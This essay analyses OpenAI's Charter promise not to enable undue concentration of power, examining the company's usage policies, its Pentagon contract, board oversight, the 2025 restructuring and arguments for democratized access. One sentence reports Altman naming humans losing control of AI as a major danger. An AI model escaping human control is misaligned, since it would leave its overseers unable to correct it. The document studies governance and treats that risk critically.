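# What OpenAI's Charter and leaders say about AGI and the concentration of power

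## What the Charter promises about uses that concentrate power

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It has since grown into a large business, OpenAI Group, under the legal control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Altman is the chief executive.

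OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, the company defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, whether a system is AGI depends on the economic work it can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. The definition helps explain why control of AGI is a political question. Anyone who runs a company, an army or a state today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or talk to the press. An owner of systems that do most work better than humans would need far fewer people.

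Under the Charter's first heading, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the good of everyone. It also promised to "avoid enabling" any use of "AI or AGI" that would "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The other headings cover safety (including a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first), technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) later also listed five principles, with "democratization" first.

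### The 2017 emails

The founders were arguing about who might control AGI before they adopted the Charter. In 2017 they concluded that building it would take billions of dollars in computing power, and they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Then they fell out over who would run that company. After Musk later sued OpenAI, OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them, so they are one party's evidence in a lawsuit, though some passages reflect poorly on everyone involved, including OpenAI.

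OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. But in an email of 13 September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to both Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation suggested he did. He had also argued that their greatest power was their freedom to quit. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual who might leave. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's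 DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it unwise to set up a company that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

In the same email, the two writers said they could not fully trust Altman's judgment and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. The struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

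Sutskever and Brockman objected to the structure itself, which they thought was dangerous whatever Musk intended and even before anyone used AGI. The power clause that OpenAI adopted the next year instead addresses how the technology is used.

### What the wording covers

The commitment can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI's deployment to spread the benefits and avoid bad uses. The duty starts only once OpenAI has such influence, and little of it remains if another laboratory builds AGI first. On the wider reading, avoiding bad uses is a separate promise that has applied from the start. The wider reading fits the text better, because the clause covers uses of "AI or AGI", and influence over AGI would be an odd way to prevent bad uses of today's chatbots. If the wider reading is right, the power clause already applies to every product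 that OpenAI sells.

The words "avoid enabling" limit the promise to OpenAI's own contribution, which could be the model, custom software or engineers. OpenAI did not promise to stop people from concentrating power with somebody else's model. It also did not specify how hard it must look for uses of its own technology that concentrate power. A company with hundreds of millions of users will enable some things it never hears about, and "avoid" could mean refusing the cases it learns about or searching for hidden ones.

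The word "or" makes harming humanity and concentrating power separate grounds for refusal, so a use that concentrates power can violate the clause even if nobody can identify any other harm.

The word "unduly" narrows this promise, as it must. Almost any useful AI shifts power a little, so without the qualifier OpenAI would have to ban its own product. A law firm with better models gains on its rivals, and a police force that reads evidence faster gains on suspects. But somebody must then decide how much concentration is too much. They could ask whether the use is lawful, whether the people affected can still remove or overrule whoever gains from it, or whether those people could undo the change later. These tests can conflict. Suppose an elected government passes a statute allowing it to monitor its opponents, then buys AI to do so. The use is lawful, but it makes it harder for voters to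 remove that government. In the Charter, OpenAI did not choose between such tests or name anyone to apply one. It did write that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity as a whole cannot lodge a complaint, and the Charter's legal force depends on OpenAI's corporate structure.

The larger gap comes from the word "uses". A company can hold great power simply by owning the best models or the data centers everybody else depends on, even if no particular use of its AI is objectionable. The Charter does not address whether OpenAI's own size or market position counts. Elsewhere it accepts that OpenAI will need "substantial resources" and will have to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which suggests that OpenAI considered some accumulation of power necessary for its mission. The promise about influence does concern OpenAI's own conduct, though, and running its own AGI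 to dominate an industry or a government would count as a use. So the clause plausibly covers what OpenAI does with AGI, but it is much harder to read it as a limit on how big OpenAI may become.

### The rules for customers and models

The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a use concentrates power, so OpenAI decides by default. It writes the rules for its customers, monitors compliance, withdraws access and hears appeals. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026.

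OpenAI's surveillance rules forbid customers to build facial recognition databases without people's consent, identify people by their physical features in real time in public spaces, score people on their social behavior, or predict from personal traits alone that someone will commit a crime. OpenAI also prohibits any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that it has not reviewed and approved.

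OpenAI prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still lets a campaign use ChatGPT to analyze polls, draft a speech for a person to deliver or brainstorm slogans. A campaign may not use it to produce messages at scale, even if a person reviews each one, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a public chatbot. The rule is meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI", which implies that OpenAI may relax it later. The company also refuses political ads on its platforms and has offered makers of voting systems free access to models for cyber defense, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*.

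The usage policies contain no separate rule against seizing power, though someone attempting it would probably break several other rules, such as those on violence, election interference or human rights. The closest thing to a direct rule forbids government customers to use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance or for "evasion of legal obligations, oversight, or accountability". That language describes quite well how an official might take power from within. But OpenAI reserves the right to exempt approved partners from certain restrictions, case by case.

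A recent OpenAI rule bars customers from using its models or their outputs to train models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's. OpenAI says such training can transfer capabilities without their safeguards. This may well be true, and the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. Because the Charter's power clause is about uses, it offers no obvious way to weigh that protection against the rule's effect on safety.

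The usage policies apply to people. OpenAI publishes a second document, the Model Spec, for the behavior of its models. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) set out "red-line principles" for all deployments. OpenAI's models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance", among other severe harms, and OpenAI will not allow their use for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". A year later, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

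The Spec ranks instructions, with its "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of software developers, then those of users. Nobody lower down can override a root rule, and root rules come only from the Spec. If training succeeds, a customer cannot get a model to break one, though OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI itself can rewrite the rules, and outsiders have to rely mostly on the text being public. The company has ruled out at least one misuse of its own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* restates OpenAI's promise that, in products such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, which users may not see, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

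OpenAI argues against training a model to refuse whenever it judges that a request would concentrate power. It says that if its models obeyed or refused according to OpenAI's own view of society's good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious argument, and it also concerns power, since a model that brought OpenAI's politics into hundreds of millions of conversations would give the company great influence. But an obedient model also obeys people with bad aims unless a specific rule stops it, so much depends on how well OpenAI has written those rules.

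### The agreement with the Defense Department

These rules matter most when the customer is a government, because governments already hold coercive power. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified operations to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Until then it had served only unclassified government work, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The deal came just after the Department's talks with Anthropic, a rival AI company, collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

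OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states three of the company's own red lines and includes extracts from the contract. The red lines and the extracts do not match exactly.

| OpenAI's stated red line | The matching contract language |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information"; since 2 March 2026, also no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
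| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a human's approval under the same law and policy |

The red lines are flat prohibitions, whereas the contract lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions that take most of their content from existing law and policy. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because the contract's limit applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the Department writes some of those rules itself.

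OpenAI anticipated the objection that a government could change the rules. It replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extracts support this only in part. They give a date for only one directive, the Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. They name the surveillance statutes but refer to other rules only as "applicable" law or directives. A lawyer for the Department could argue that "applicable" law means the law in force at the time of use.

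The surveillance language improved within days. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that extends the ban to personal data bought commercially. This closed an important gap, because American agencies can buy records from data brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amended ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information on Americans that the Department collects while looking for something else.

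The Pentagon agreement's red line on surveillance also protects only Americans, which is a large omission given that the Charter's promise is to humanity. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out "mass surveillance" across all deployments, without specifying whose citizens. The Pentagon agreement's red line covers only mass *domestic* surveillance, and OpenAI did not explain the difference in its account of the deal.

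Enforcement falls mainly to OpenAI. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the Department, and OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the contract does not provide. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must fly without a connection, but less so for a system that picks targets in a data center and sends orders over a network. In that case, protection depends on the safety software and the human-control rules.

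Critics struggled to see why the Department had accepted these limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* called it "perplexing" that two of OpenAI's red lines appeared to be exactly the demands on which the Anthropic agreement had failed. Either the Department had changed its mind or the wording restricted it less in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI replied that its cloud deployment, safety software and cleared staff made its limits easier to enforce, and that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every laboratory, and it opposed designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

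The Intercept (2026) argued separately that the public should not expect any proof that the limits hold. This objection seems to me harder to answer.

Better contract language would not settle the question, because the deployment is classified and only people who work for the two parties to the deal can observe it.

If OpenAI could veto any military use, a private company could overrule an elected government, which would also concentrate power. But if it defers to the law, its limits are only as strong as the law and the officials who interpret it. OpenAI has tried to compromise by signing a contract that relies on the law while running its own technical controls.

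In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* launched an initiative to give democratic oversight bodies the expertise and tools to check how governments use AI for national security. These bodies may be able to see what the public cannot, but they oversee the government's conduct, and OpenAI still decides whether to approve a national security customer.

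## Checks on the people who run OpenAI

OpenAI writes and enforces its own rules on how people use its AI, so its promise about power also depends on whether anyone can overrule its leaders. At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, an interviewer asked Altman whether the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. "No one person should be trusted here." He said that the board could fire him and that he had no super-voting shares, which carry extra votes and can let a founder control a company while owning little of it. He added that people should not trust one company either.

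Altman held no ordinary shares in OpenAI. He originally declined them to keep a majority of the board independent of the company, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (2023). Holding no shares removed one motive for chasing profit, but a chief executive's power comes mostly from the job. Paul Graham, Altman's mentor, told the New York Times that one possible reason Altman did work that would not make him richer was that "he likes power".

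OpenAI had described two more checks that February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The first was a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. The second was a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests and, if safety required it, cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders.

OpenAI introduced checks on directors, investors and employees when it created its for-profit company, which OpenAI (2019) announced as OpenAI LP. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

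### The dismissal of November 2023

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless he and Brockman came back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered Altman a job and said it would match the pay of anyone who followed him. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part. Four days after the firing, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

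On one reading, the check worked, because the directors removed Altman as chief executive and no shareholder had the votes to stop them. Altman took this view at Davos in January 2024, according to *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024). Asked about his earlier statement that the board could fire him, he said, "The board did that." He said that the board had "all of the power there" and that he had not thought about returning until board members called him the next morning. He also complained that such a board needed "some accountability too".

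On the other reading, the check failed, because the board could not keep the company running without Altman after dismissing him. The employees held shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman took their willingness to risk their equity as proof of commitment to the mission, but it was also evidence of their commitment to him.

The second reading fits the outcome better. A legal power to remove someone is a weak check if the people who use it have to reverse themselves within a week and then lose their seats. But the episode was a poor test of whether the nonprofit would put safety ahead of profit, because an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The staff's leverage may also fade if Sutskever and Brockman were right in 2017 that the freedom to quit would matter less once OpenAI was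 on track to AGI.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests, would run the business. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Investors had a strong interest in the change. Those in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

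The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to reconsider its restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. At closing, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

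A 26% stake would not normally give anyone control. The Foundation's control comes instead from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions under which the state agreed not to object:

- OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.
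- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights.

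Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, had campaigned against the original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the 2024 proposal and the final result on eight points.

| Point of comparison | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
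| Nonprofit control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| Commitment to a mostly independent board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
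| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education, science | Health and disease, resilience to AI |

The coalition judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit's loss of authority over AGI bears most directly on the concentration of power. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded them. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market. A handful of directors would have made this very large decision, but they would have had no duty to make money from AGI. Today the Foundation has no separate right to govern AGI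 and must rely on its committee and its power over appointments. The attorneys general's conditions also do not preserve the old power to cancel equity obligations.

The appointment power has its own weakness, because most Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Removing the company's directors for neglecting the mission would mostly mean removing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the attorneys general require directors with both roles to take annual training in their duties to each board. The training can remind these directors which duty applies, but they would still be judging the company as insiders.

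Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in twelve months. Not For Private Gain warned that they could use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. That would be difficult with the stakes held in October 2025. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, the other owners would have to cast about 90% of their combined 74% in favor, so they would need Microsoft's votes. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

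Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases.

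Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony in its review of the first ten months, but found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part that "ensures safety". The coalition could not tell what part, if any, the committee had played in the decisions before a serious security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The committee's part-time directors can stop a release only if somebody tells them what is wrong, and they appear to depend on the company they supervise for that information.

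### What replaced the profit cap

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so an investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have been worth $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, that investor would keep the full $5 billion. The Foundation now gains only when its own shares rise in value, as other shareholders do.

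Whether the nonprofit is better off depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps together allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small direct stake under the old structure, its share would compare as follows:

| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
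| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In general, the caps give the nonprofit more once the total exceeds the combined caps by about 35%. OpenAI designed them for the case where it builds something that captures much of the world's economy. They would be worth a great deal in that case, but little if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success.

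The real break-even point is unknown because OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor and has not published the final terms. It expected lower multiples in later rounds, but lower multiples on much larger investments could still have produced a very high cap in dollars. The Foundation's 26% stake also shrinks whenever OpenAI Group sells new shares and the Foundation does not buy its portion. If new investors received 10% of the enlarged company, for example, the stake would fall to 23.4%.

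The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and the Foundation receives more shares the further the price exceeds that mark. Tenfold growth from the October 2025 valuation would make the company worth about $5 trillion, before counting new shares. The warrant could recover some of what the nonprofit gave up with the cap, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough of its terms for outsiders to calculate how much. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would also give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public needed caution.

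Altman explained the change in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does hold down profits, and a capped company has trouble raising money if its rivals have no cap. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, added that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives", whereas the excess above a cap might come late or never. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion, though in March it had planned to spend at least about $1 billion over the following year.

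Altman's argument is weaker as a reason to drop the profit cap entirely. If many companies share the market, a high cap will rarely limit investors' returns, so keeping it costs them little. The cap matters most if one company pulls far ahead, but OpenAI no longer has one. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter published that month, had warned that dropping the caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

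### The Charter's legal force and Musk's lawsuit

The restructuring also changed how far the Charter binds OpenAI. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter could be enforced because the nonprofit managed the company and the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors to their duties.

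OpenAI Group's obligation is looser. California's agreement requires it to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. But OpenAI did not write the Charter's commitments into OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which legally binds its directors. Not For Private Gain made this point about the stop-and-assist clause, and it also applies to the power clause.

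The Charter still has some legal weight. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke its agreements with them. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, whom Delaware voters elect, also represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, who cannot bring the complaint themselves. A case based on the power clause alone would be hard to win because "unduly" is open to so much interpretation. The agreement with California also does not list a change to the Charter among the events that require 21 days' notice.

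The stricter duty to ignore shareholders' interests might help, but it covers only "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets those words. They may or may not cover a contract that gives a government new means of surveillance. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement.

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His claims against them were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

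On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict did not establish whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

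### The board today and a stock market listing

The Foundation's board has eleven members: Taylor, Kolter, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Christiano, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Only D'Angelo and Altman were directors when the board dismissed Altman. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also sits on the safety committee. Nine of the eleven also serve on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano and Kolter attend its meetings as non-voting observers, which gives the Foundation the two separate directors that Delaware required within a year.

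OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain questions how much that designation means, because Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Altman still holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers going without shares a mistake. He told Vanity Fair that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think that way about money. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", then said he wanted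 interesting and impactful work and a chance to leave a mark. OpenAI has announced no super-voting shares for him, and it would need the Foundation's approval to create any that voted on directors.

A stock market listing will test these arrangements. According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, and Altman published a post at the same time arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. He has since ruled out a listing in 2026. He says that a nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after it lists, and that the mission will take priority over returns if the two conflict, even if the share price "falls a lot".

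Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, divided control differently. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors. Altman has no comparable block of votes, so on paper it would be easier to remove him than to outvote Anthropic's founders. In practice, his position depends on a board whose members know that most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats when he returned.

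Selling shares to the public would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, but it would not by itself affect the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in place after a listing. Under California's agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company.

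## Spreading access to AI and decisions about it

OpenAI's leaders argue that nobody should hold AGI alone. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Altman wrote on his blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he saw was to share the technology broadly, so that no one has the ring.

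The idea goes back at least to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), in which OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. OpenAI predicted that "democratized access" would help decentralize power. It proposed that society agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI and that users have a lot of discretion within them. It hoped that "the institutions of the world" would eventually set those bounds, and it called for public consultation on major decisions.

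In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a "small handful of companies" will control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work) or people will hold power in a decentralized way. His first principle, democratization, is that everyone should get access to AI and that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, should settle the key decisions. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that one of OpenAI's three main goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

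Together, these statements amount to an argument that cheap access to AI lets individuals do more and so narrows the gap between them and large institutions. In this argument, democratic processes then settle the questions that people cannot settle individually, such as what AI systems may do at all.

### Does access narrow the gap?

The claim that access to AI helps individuals is plausible. Altman and Pachocki's examples include navigating a medical bill, starting a small business and understanding a legal decision. People who can't afford a professional gain the most from such help, and ChatGPT has a free version. As evidence of its reach, OpenAI's policy agenda cites the fact that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. This is weak evidence, since most of the world's workers earn far less than that.

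The claim that access narrows the gap between individuals and institutions is much weaker, because institutions get access too and can buy more of it. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees can do 10,000 times the work of one person. A free assistant then gives each individual the equivalent of ten extra workers, while the company buys the equivalent of a million. The individual can now do eleven times as much, but the company's advantage has grown from 10,000 to 1 to about 92,000 to 1. The gap narrows only if individuals' abilities grow by a larger factor than those of institutions.

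Wider access to AI will sometimes help individuals against powerful institutions. A tenant in a dispute with a large landlord may need only one good legal answer, while a landlord who already has many lawyers gains little from another. Cheap AI should erode the advantage of institutions that are strong because they have expertise others lack. But when their strength comes from doing more of something, such as running experiments, trading or sending messages, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the most computing power. Access to AI also wouldn't restore the leverage people would lose if employers and governments no longer needed their work.

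Altman has conceded part of this, writing in a February 2025 essay that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). He was willing to consider "strange-sounding ideas", including a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. This addresses the right problem, because it would share out computing power and not just permission to use AI. But whoever funded the budgets and decided their size would be very powerful.

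### Access without control

Even when OpenAI gives people generous access to its AI, it still sets the prices, writes the terms, chooses the model's default behavior and can withdraw the service. A "personal AGI" is used by one person, but OpenAI can change it at any time unless that person can also run it without the company.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that in "Our principles", Altman presents end users' access to AGI as the alternative to control by a few companies and does not mention having many competing providers. It argues that by this logic, OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralization.

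Altman's own account of the danger strengthens the objection. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported that Altman named two ways AI could go very badly in September 2026. Humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could gain enormous power, for example by using AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". A company could do this most easily if everyone used its assistant, so universal access does not protect against it.

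The risk grows when an assistant can act for its user as well as answer questions. Since mid-2026 all the major AI companies, including OpenAI, have released personal agents that can shop, make bookings and deal with government services for a person. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) argues that a dominant provider could charge merchants high commissions, steer users toward its partners and select the news they see. It could also use what it knows about each user to charge them the most they would pay. The article draws on a longer Open Markets Institute report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*.

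Colville accepts that these risks are lower if users can easily switch to another agent. He worries most about companies that can tie an agent to products people already depend on, and counts 29 such products at Google and 18 at Microsoft. OpenAI entered the market without its own operating system or email service, so in this respect it is a challenger whose success could make the market less concentrated. But an agent that has spent years learning a person's habits, contacts and finances would be hard to leave, whichever company made it.

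A provider can also keep its strongest models to itself. Another of Altman and Pachocki's three goals is an automated AI researcher, and they expect that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If OpenAI uses such a system internally before it releases anything comparable, the public will always have weaker AI than OpenAI does. There may be good safety reasons for the delay. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks outweighed the benefits, and in "Our principles" Altman wrote that he could imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience". So OpenAI is most likely to restrict access when its models are most powerful, which is when unequal access would matter most.

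Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns a century ago. The comparison supports their claim that broad access can transform ordinary life. But households gained power over the electric company through public regulation of prices and, in much of rural America, through customer-owned cooperatives, rather than through access to electricity itself.

### Open weights, competition and oversight

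OpenAI has three replies to the charge that access is not control. One is that it also releases open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, modify it and keep it permanently, which removes the provider's control. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* notes that OpenAI has released two such language models since 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026).

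OpenAI has not released the weights of its frontier models, so this reply applies only to its weaker models. Open weights also conflict with the Charter's power clause, because OpenAI can cut off a government that uses ChatGPT to spy on its opponents but cannot recall a model that the government has downloaded.

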